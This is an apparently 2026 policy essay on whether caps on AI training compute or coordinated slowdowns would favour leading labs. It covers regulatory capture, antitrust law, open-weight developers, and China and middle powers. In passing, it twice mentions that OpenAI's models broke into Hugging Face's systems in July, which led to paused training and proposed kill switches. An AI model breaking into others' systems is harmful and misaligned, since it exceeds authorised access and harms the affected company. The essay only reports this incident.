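Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Sacks answered the next day in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed no one's permission. If they did not, he wrote, their campaign would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". He accused them of wanting a cartel, an approval process that would displace product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who were not even at the frontier. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that the vice president said such companies came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse". It adds that none of the companies backing the idea had named a model it would delay.

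Sacks proposed a fair test of whether the leaders mean what they say, but a sincere company could fail it. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others and gains little if its aim is for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic has said that a pause by one company would only change who the front-runner is. Two companies did not set the pace by themselves either, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led Artificial Analysis' index in the autumn.

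The leading developers have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both pauses followed safety failures, so they fit equally well with a genuine fear of AI and with Sacks's explanation that the companies fear lawsuits and unreliable products.

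### The smaller firms' complaint

Smaller developers say that any slowdown would affect them too. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, puts his institute's model about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he told NPR that in an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today" would dominate the market. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which he thought made the timing worse for everyone else. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" would lock in the lead of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and customers.

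Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that when incumbents lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on quality, so they sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Perplexity, an AI search company, said scepticism is right whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its market position. The same reasoning supports scepticism of a company that opposes regulation because its rivals want it. A slowdown could benefit the leading developers and hurt Cohere, Perplexity and Bellamy's institute.

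Amodei had answered much of this on X in August. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. His examples were California's current law, which he said exempts companies below $500 million, an earlier California bill with a lower limit, and federal testing that would be stricter for frontier models. In Anthropic's preferred version, pacing would slow only the best models, not those catching up. "This hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers", he wrote. He added that AI concentrates power mainly because it needs so much computing, regardless of the rules.

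Amodei and the smaller firms are mostly describing different rules. If every developer had to stop, Bellamy's institute would stay six months behind throughout the freeze. If only the leaders slowed down, it could use the time to catch up. As the example of the leader and the follower showed, a cap at the size of the leaders' largest runs falls between these two rules. Bellamy and Frosst are right about a freeze, but as far as I can see, neither has explained how a limit on leaders alone would hurt them.

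Amodei's reply has weak points. He was describing Anthropic's preferred version, and legislators may pass another. California's exemption is also less complete than he suggested, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue must still report serious safety incidents if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. Exemptions also end when a challenger succeeds, and since Amodei supports testing open-weight models once they get close to the frontier, a developer would face the full rules at about the time it became a serious competitor.

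Exempting small companies also does not help those just behind the leaders. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its nearest rivals more. Meta and xAI, the companies most likely to overtake Anthropic, are far too large for any exemption. Amodei's post does less to answer this version of the capture charge than any other.

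### What a cap would cost the leaders

A cap directly burdens the developers that would have exceeded it, which at first are the leaders. They have bought chips and built data centers for larger runs, and would have to find other uses for them. This is a good reason to doubt that a cap simply benefits incumbents. But a company can still benefit overall from a restriction if it also binds its closest rivals.

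Suppose two leading developers can each spend $10 billion on a larger training run. If only one does, it takes customers from the other, so both feel they must. If both do, neither gains on the other, and each has spent $10 billion to win whatever new business the better models bring. A cap that binds both therefore raises their profits if that new business is worth less than $10 billion to each, and lowers them if it is worth more. The example leaves out other developers. If a third company could exceed the cap, both leaders would lose customers to it.

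The American Conservative places the leaders in the first situation. It argues that AI companies lose money because they have to keep up with one another, and that pacing would let them cut spending without fear of more aggressive rivals. This fits OpenAI reasonably well, since its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was its highest ever but its costs grew faster and its losses widened. The argument is a poor fit for Anthropic. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the summer, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, and Karpf notes that it had two profitable quarters in a row. Better models were surely not the only cause of that growth, but a company growing so fast has a lot to lose if its models stop improving.

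Amodei's proposals and a strict cap therefore call for different judgements about motive. Pacing might well suit a leader that wants to spend less and keep its customers. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave the leaders selling old models that could barely improve, and they have not asked for one. MIRI, the main advocate of a cap that low, has no models to sell. If MIRI is a Baptist in Yandle's sense, the leaders would have to stand to profit from its proposal to be the bootleggers. Under its draft they would keep their best models but lose the growth their investors are paying for.

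### What compliance costs do to a market

The clearest evidence that a well-meant rule can help large companies comes from data protection. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018, which raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 of the world's most popular websites used, before and after that date, for services such as advertising and audience measurement.

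In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller vendors, so a measure of concentration in the vendor market rose by 17% in relative terms. Most of the rise came from vendors that use personal data, as one would expect if the law caused it. AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* named Google and Facebook as the winners. According to the published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

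The study supports the second of the three claims but not the first. The largest companies gained, at least for some months, from a law meant to protect people from companies like them. The study does not show whether the law was worth having, since the gain in privacy could outweigh a temporary loss of competition.

The study's bearing on AI depends on why the websites kept the large vendors. In slides on the study, Johnson and colleagues suggest that larger firms have more resources for compliance, and that customers may prefer larger vendors because their products are better. The GDPR had no general exemption for small companies. Such an exemption for AI would address the first reason but not the second. A hospital or bank might well prefer an AI supplier that official evaluators had inspected, and an exempt company would have no inspection to show.

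If a compliance cost is the same for every company, one with a tenth of the revenue pays ten times the share of its revenue. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue of $65 billion. The same bill would take 40% of revenue from a company with $500 million. A smaller company would presumably need a much smaller inspection, so 40% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Even a tenth of the price would be 4% of its revenue, which is a lot for a company that is probably already losing money.

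Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, accepts that large companies comply more easily but thinks rules can still be worthwhile. Restaurant chains comply with food-safety law more easily than family restaurants do, he writes, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is somewhat weak, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. His other example, the car industry, is closer. It is concentrated, but he does not think regulation is the main reason. The same is probably true of frontier AI, where the price of chips and data centers keeps out far more companies than the price of an audit would. Compliance costs matter most to mid-tier developers like Cohere, which can pay for serious models but have little money to spare.

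A cap by itself creates almost no fixed cost, because a developer complies by not exceeding it. The costs come from the rules that accompany it, such as the requirements for approvals and monitored facilities in the MIRI draft. The evidence from the GDPR applies much more to those rules than to the cap itself. A cap that required monitoring only at very large data centers would largely avoid the problem.

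A different worry is that an industry can win over its inspectors after the rule is in place. Karpf doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic would stay independent, because they would earn far less than the people beside them and would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei points out that bank supervisors also work inside banks, but Karpf replies that they are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. A limit in FLOP would leave inspectors little to judge, so companies would instead lobby over the number and what counts towards it.

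### A law and an agreement

Sacks told the leaders to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law, and in the same post advised them to agree not to build superintelligence. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Companies that promise each other to slow down may therefore break the law, although each could probably decide to do so independently without breaking it.

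American courts judge most agreements between companies by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a coordinated pause closely resembles such an agreement. An earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), works through four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers stop work on dangerous kinds of model when one fails a safety test.

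| Version | What the developers do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to stop when any party's model fails | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to stop | Lower than for a contract, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
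| Legal requirement | They obey a statute or regulation | None |

A pause achieves little unless companies notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating, and these features also prove that an agreement exists. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan for evaluators who verify what every company does to a rule that railway companies once lobbied for. Companies that wanted to keep prices up sought a duty to publish their rates because publication exposed secret discounts. The mechanisms are similar, though a company might want its rivals checked because it fears their models as well as competition on price.

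Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of American engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that price competition would make engineering unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A cap on training runs may also look less like a limit on output than a pause does, because it restricts one input and lets companies keep selling and improving their products. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it of years in court, triple damages and separate suits by state attorneys general.

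On 18 September, five days after Sacks's post, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). They sued in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of all paying subscribers. The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal deal largely on 12 September, when the other three companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They trace the deal's beginnings to a July statement by senior staff at several companies about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

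The plaintiffs claim that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, which is a different injury from the one the smaller firms fear. If the plaintiffs are right, a rival outside the deal should find it easier to attract them as customers. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may jointly ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving an agreement, since courts have refused to treat rivals' parallel behaviour as a conspiracy by itself. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. The companies have not named a single model they delayed, which makes critics doubt their sincerity but also makes it harder to show that they restricted anything. The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs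 opposed in October (Koenig (2026), *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that ruling does not decide whether there was an agreement.

A cap set by law avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with anyone. A treaty that countries carried out through their own laws would avoid it too. The risk arises before a law is passed. In Aguirre's example, the United States begins by asking companies to stop larger runs, and a request from officials does not by itself protect competitors who then agree among themselves to comply. Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin work on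 giving the public confidence in safety. Felstead would prefer a statute but thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. In the meantime, he wants the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on when a pause is acceptable. He opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

Antitrust law does not protect smaller firms from capture itself, however. In 1961 the Supreme Court heard a case about railways that had campaigned together for laws to hurt the trucking business. It held that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors to seek legislation jointly, even when they hope to damage a rival. The leading AI companies could therefore lobby together for a cap that they might not lawfully agree on in private. A smaller company that the cap harmed would have no antitrust claim against them for lobbying, and would need the law itself to include protections for it.

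## What would a cap do to developers of open-weight models?

A cap near today's frontier would probably help developers of open-weight models, because the closed leaders could not pull further ahead while others caught up. A cap as low as MIRI's would leave open-weight developers little to sell, since their new models would have to compete with stronger ones that people can already download. Much also depends on the rules that accompany the cap. Governments that limit training for safety have a reason to limit publishing too, because nobody can recall a published model.

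### Why limits on training lead to other limits

Open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders in early 2026 and could catch up if the leaders had to stop. Customers would then have less reason to pay for a closed model, because they could download one nearly as good.

Many people who want a cap worry that a developer will release the weights of a dangerous model. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable disk. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, no authority can find every copy, and Barnett considers such a release almost impossible to reverse.

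He therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training a dangerous model. If they succeeded, they would not need to police publication. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow models trained with more compute than any model with a public estimate, so governments would have to trust that those models were safe in anyone's hands or add a rule on release. A lower cap would make a ban on publishing less necessary, but developers would have less capable models to publish.

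Proposals for a cap include other restrictions to prevent evasion. Anyone can continue training a published model, so the MIRI draft also limits post-training. Developers can spread one training run across many small clusters, and Barnett notes that small groups are still publishing research on how to do this. His regime would restrict that research. It might also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, which could affect people who never train models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. A memory limit below that total would make it unlawful to run the largest open models on unmonitored private hardware.

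Barnett also recommends that, before any cap exists, governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to use chips through the cloud. Small users would still have access to computing power, but the cloud company could cut them off.

### Three developers under two limits

MIRI estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars, or occupy 16 H100s for 730 days. The table scales those figures in proportion. The last row is the roughest estimate because chip prices will change before many developers attempt a run that large.

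| Size of run (FLOP) | What happens at this size | Approximate cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's monitoring begins | $10,000 | 7 days |
| 10^23 | MIRI's limit on post-training | $100,000 | 73 days |
| 10^24 | MIRI's limit on new training | $1 million | 2 years |
| 10^27 | The high limit | $1 billion | 2,000 years |

Under the MIRI draft, a university group with 16 H100s could keep its chips on its own premises, because only larger clusters have to move to monitored facilities. It could use all of them for a week without approval, but not for longer. The cap itself would hardly matter, since the group would take two years to reach it.

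The ban on research into better training methods would matter much more. On Barnett's figures, the group could repeat the experiments behind the Transformer on these chips in less than an hour. It would have plenty of computing power to find the next such method, but the draft would forbid that research. In approved runs, monitors would probably check that the group used only algorithms from before the agreement. Under a cap of 10^27, the group could continue as it does now.

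Suppose a start-up adapts an open-weight model to handle insurance claims. The MIRI draft would let it use any model published before the agreement and up to 10^23 FLOP for each round of post-training. That much compute would take 12 days on 100 rented H100s and cost about $100,000. It is probably ample for teaching a model one industry's documents and procedures.

But the start-up would be building on a model that never got much better, while the owner of a stronger closed model could sell to the same insurers. The start-up would also quickly outgrow its own hardware. One copy of a one-terabyte model would fill most of the memory in a 16-chip cluster, so to serve many customers the start-up would have to use a smaller model or rent chips in a monitored facility. Under a cap of 10^27, the start-up would gain more than the university group, because the models it can download would keep improving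 until their developers reached the cap.

Under the MIRI draft, a company that trains models from scratch would lose most of its business. Nobody could lawfully repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The company could still train a model for a million dollars, but so could hundreds of others, and customers could download a better, older model for free.

Under a cap of 10^27, the same company could still train much larger models. If its last run was the size of Llama 3.1-405B, it could make the next one 26 times larger, which would take about two years at the frontier's fivefold yearly growth. A company at DeepSeek-R1's size would need about 3.4 years. To reach the cap, either would need about 100,000 H100s for four months, which would cost about $3 billion to buy at 2025 prices. That is expensive, but the cap would prevent the leaders from responding with a larger run. A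 rule against publishing models of that size would undo this benefit, because the company would become a closed developer with few customers.

### What open-weight developers object to

Most of the public objections from supporters of open weights in 2026 concern rules other than a cap. The fullest statement is an open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft (2026) published. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models.

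The signatories concede that publishing a model means losing control of it and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They want governments to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", widen access to computing power and keep distillation legal.

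The objections in the open-weights letter are to bans on publishing, so a signatory could still favour a limit on training. OpenAI signed the letter. Four days after it appeared, 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published a separate letter about pacing (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the open-weights letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

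Other objections concern testing before release. On 29 July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned in the Financial Times that a few groups might come to control AI, and complained of regulatory capture. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports that he was referring to a voluntary testing scheme that the White House was about to announce. It also reports that Meta, citing security, had just released Muse Spark as a closed model.

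An open publisher could not obey some proposed rules. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that American legislators proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. A company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies that other people have downloaded. Liability for harm raises a similar problem, since a publisher might have to pay for what somebody else did with a modified copy. A simple cap imposes neither obligation, because the developer's duty ends when training does. An open publisher could therefore reasonably prefer a cap to a licence or to broad liability.

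The European developers came closer to opposing a cap when they rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. France's Mistral said that some incumbents were pushing for rules "designed to favour them over competitors", according to Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026), *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs said that using "arbitrary thresholds" to enforce a gap between large laboratories and newcomers would discourage open work near the frontier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted faster AI development but backed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies.

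According to Constantin (2026) in *'A cover for the negligence'*, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said at the end of that month that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that his next model would close much of the gap. Mistral was raising money for the computing power to train larger models and had no plans to slow down.

A cap of 10^27 would suit that plan, since it would stop the leaders from scaling up while Mistral spent the money, but a cap of 10^24 would ruin it. Nobody had asked him about either number. stol.it's *Europa beurteilt US-Warnungen vor KI-Apokalypse skeptisch* pointed out that it was unclear how capable a model would have to be before its developer had to slow down. The September statements are therefore good evidence that European developers distrust the leaders, but weak evidence of how they would respond to a particular cap.

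Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. A cap set in FLOP would not depend on measuring it.

Chinese open-weight developers appear to have made no public statement about training caps, but a Chinese state newspaper criticised the American companies' campaign as an attempt to hold back AI development in China, according to stol.it. Possible US sanctions are a more immediate threat to Chinese developers. AsiaOne reports that the Trump administration was considering sanctioning them for allegedly stealing closed technology.

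In a reply that Anthropic published three days after the July letter, Amodei denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping it would set the main publishers of open models back more than a cap of 10^27 would, since they are still some way from reaching that cap.

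Amodei's strongest argument is that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. The signatories' argument that defenders need equal access rests mainly on cybersecurity, where a defender can often repair a flaw as soon as someone finds it. That argument may not hold for vaccines. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if tests kept open rivals off the market, but this does not reduce the biological danger.

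The same test would also affect open and closed developers differently. If a closed model fails, its owner can add filters, monitor how customers use it and try again. An open developer has fewer remedies, because users can remove the filters. Amodei mentions research on training methods that might make open models safer, and thinks tests should decide whether those methods work. Until such methods exist, equal tests could in practice block the release of open models at capability levels where closed models remained on sale. Barnett would go further and prevent anyone from training or releasing a model he considers catastrophically dangerous.

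### Do open models spread power?

The letter's signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers, cloud companies and chip makers, and so keep the gains from AI "broadly shared". The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument, because a closed developer's customers have to accept its rules even in an emergency. Hugging Face told reporters that it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because the closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

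But a user who downloads a model still needs hardware. At 2025 prices, the 13 H100s needed to hold a one-terabyte model cost about $400,000 and run a single copy. A company with millions of users has to own a data center or rent space in one. Open weights therefore move much of the user's dependence from the model's owner to whoever owns the chips. The user is still better off, because they can take the same model to another cloud company if the first one raises its prices. A training cap would not change who owns the chips, however, and today's leaders own or rent a large share of them.

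Nvidia gains whichever model people choose. Wider use of open models could increase its chip sales (Shepard, 2026), and Il Foglio reports that it has committed $26 billion to building them. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, argues that open models let a country run AI on its own hardware. Most countries would have to buy that hardware from abroad, often from Nvidia.

Open models also depend on a sponsor willing to pay for a training run and give away the result. Nvidia has a commercial reason to do so as long as free models increase demand for its chips. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 but later kept Muse Spark closed. When a sponsor stops releasing models, people can keep using those they have already downloaded, but they get no successor.

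A cap would ease this dependence by limiting how much a sponsor has to spend. Without one, the price of matching the frontier rises as the leaders' runs grow. Under a cap of 10^27, that price would start at about a billion dollars and fall as chips improved, so a group of governments could plausibly pay for an open model as large as any the leaders could lawfully train. Under a cap of 10^24, a single university could do it, though its model would be weaker than the closed models trained before the cap. The July letter calls on governments to provide computing power for researchers and start-ups and to invest in shared training data. Under a high cap, that money would bring open developers much closer to the leaders than it does now, when the leaders can always spend more.

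## Would a cap lock in the leading states?

A government can fund a large training run only if it can get the chips, and two countries have most of them. China has strong developers, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates and India have models or building plans that a low cap would cut short. Most developing countries have neither, so a cap would take away an option they might use later, and that loss is harder to value.

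### Where the chips are

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had identified, China had about 15%, and all other countries had roughly a tenth. These shares are rough because the survey covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese operators have reasons to hide theirs. The same year, researchers at Oxford University found large AI data centers in only 32 countries, with almost none in Africa or South America.

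A state can host a data center without controlling it. Under plans announced in 2025, Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, would hold several hundred thousand chips. But OpenAI and Oracle would operate the site, and the chips would need a license from Washington.

The table compares some announced chip totals with the lowest and highest proposed caps. It uses MIRI's figure that 16 H100s need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. The times are only a guide, because the table treats every chip as an H100 and assumes they all work on one run, which none of the owners intends.

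| Computing power | Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | 5,448 | 2 days | 6 years |
| Sites planned by Cassava Technologies in five African countries | 12,000 | 1 day | 2.7 years |
| Chips the Indian government subsidises for local developers | 38,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |
| One of the European Union's planned "AI gigafactories" | 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

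All four could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations within days. Only the Indian and European chips could reach 10^27 within a year, and India's are spread over many sites and users. A low cap would therefore restrict training runs these states could do now, while a high one would not restrict most of them for years.

### China and the export controls

Amodei's first essay on pacing, published on 12 September 2026, proposed slowing the frontier and keeping American chips from China. The next day, *Targeting China's AI*, in the state-run Global Times, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It objected mainly to the order of the steps. It argued that Amodei wanted to choke off China first, by banning sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on distillation and guarding model weights against theft, and to have the United States negotiate a slowdown only after its lead had widened.

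Amodei's own words give Global Times' argument some support. According to its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, he wrote that these measures could widen America's lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period he considers most important geopolitically. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to slow it down.

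Amodei would deny that this is a contradiction, since he thinks an authoritarian state with the strongest AI would be dangerous in itself. But the objection describes his policy accurately. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, had already told the US Senate that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. In his November essay, Amodei again wanted coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

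Chinese officials were more guarded than the newspaper. On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). Asked directly the next day about the American calls for a slowdown, he said that China wanted stronger safeguards to stop AI getting out of control, that no single country or company could find a solution alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown, and he did not mention a limit on computation.

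Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, misread a harsher official remark from that week, presenting the Commerce Ministry's charge that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" as a reply to the essay. The ministry had made the charge on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to an American advisory about distillation (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026).

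To Beijing, export controls can look like a cap that applies only to China. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai write that the Biden administration looked for what limits a country's AI capability, then placed controls along the whole chain from chip design to model training. A Chinese official who sees the controls this way would judge any new limit by whether it replaced them or added to them.

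The earlier example of a leader and a follower can show how much this matters. Suppose the largest Chinese runs are a tenth the size of the largest American ones, which would grow fivefold a year without a cap. Tighter export controls slow the growth of Chinese runs. The middle column shows a pacing agreement under which American runs double each year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly growth of Chinese runs | No limit on American runs | American runs double each year | Cap at the present American size |
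|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (no effective controls) | Gap stays tenfold | Gap closes in 2.5 years | Gap closes in 1.4 years |
| 2.5-fold | Gap doubles every year | Gap closes in about 10 years | Gap closes in 2.5 years |
| 1.5-fold (severe controls) | Gap more than triples every year | Gap grows by a third every year | Gap closes in 5.7 years |

The objection is strongest against pacing with severe controls, because China would fall further behind even though the Americans had slowed down. Under a fixed cap China would eventually catch up, but severe controls would delay that beyond the three to five years that Amodei considers decisive. If China could add no chips at all, it would stay second for as long as the cap lasted.

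The table counts only computation, and past controls have held back Chinese hardware more than Chinese models. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, from the American research organisation Asia Society, estimated that the gap between the two countries' best models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two to three while Washington kept tightening the controls. That estimate is lower than the others cited earlier, and Epoch AI found little change in the gap.

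### China under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would treat China much better than pacing would. China would have the veto and inspection rights described earlier and could buy chips more easily than now. Even a shortage of advanced chips would hardly affect a run as small as 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that the strategic interests of both powers "must be accommodated".

China would still be second, because American companies would keep better closed models and Washington could go on refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment. With chip research restricted as well, China might never build a chip industry equal to the one that supplies the United States. Beijing would probably have less reason to sign if it were confident that its own chipmakers would catch up without a cap than if it expected to fall behind.

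China also has bargaining power that India lacked in 1996, because a slowdown among the leaders fails without China. Researchers at Fudan University made a similar point about a proposal to require laboratories in several countries to pause together under verification. On 30 August a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that AI talks would depend on the United States proving that its own companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules (Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026)). The United States would go some way towards meeting that condition if it first imposed a cap on itself, but not if it offered one while its own companies were only volunteering to slow down.

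Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted in AP's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), said that each side wants to ensure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over it. A cap enforced through the chip supply would create one, and the United States and its allies control most of that supply today. Neither government sounded willing to accept second place. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a top Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere, and President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

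### The middle powers

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop some middle powers from repeating training runs they have already done. In 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model from 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the limit.

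France and the rest of the European Union would do much better under a cap of 10^27. The EU announced in 2025 that it would help pay for several gigafactories of around 100,000 advanced chips each. Without a cap, a public site of that size might well be too small for frontier training by the time it opened, but under this cap it would be as large as any developer needed for a single run. If they build the sites, European governments have a stronger interest in a high cap than their companies' complaints in September suggest.

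India is further from the limit. In 2024 its government approved a programme of about $1.2 billion over five years for chips, data, training and start-ups, and later chose the company Sarvam AI to build a national language model. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost a billion dollars by the earlier estimate, so the programme's whole budget would pay for only one. A cap at that level would not restrict India for years. A cap at 10^24 would restrict it almost immediately, though a developer could still train a modest model in Indian languages or adapt a foreign one.

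Britain's best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so a cap would affect it through Google regardless of the British government's view. Britain's own asset is the AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. The institute would have more work, and the government more influence, under a capability threshold than under a limit on FLOP, which inspectors can check by counting chips and hours. The UAE, by contrast, has money, energy and land for data centers, and a limit on computation would reduce the value of all three.

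Amodei's second step would also divide the middle powers by their form of government. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits first, and democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones afterwards as far as possible, though he says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Britain, France and India could expect to take part in the first stage, but the UAE could not, even though it may host more of America's computing power than any of them.

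Some middle powers have already faced a limit on AI chips that did not apply to the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. It put no limit on chip sales to 18 allies, including Britain and France, and restricted most other countries, including India and the UAE, to about 50,000 advanced chips each over two years unless they obtained special approval. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Countries restricted by the rule have good reason to ask who would decide which states a new scheme limits.

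### Countries that could not reach the cap

The highest proposed cap would not soon constrain most developing countries. Even the 12,000 chips that Cassava, an African technology company, planned for South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco would have to run for almost three years to reach it. The lowest cap would rule out runs that these countries could afford, because a run just above 10^24 FLOP costs a little over a million dollars, and a company in Lagos can rent the chips abroad. But under that cap, the company could still train a new model as large as any that Google could lawfully train.

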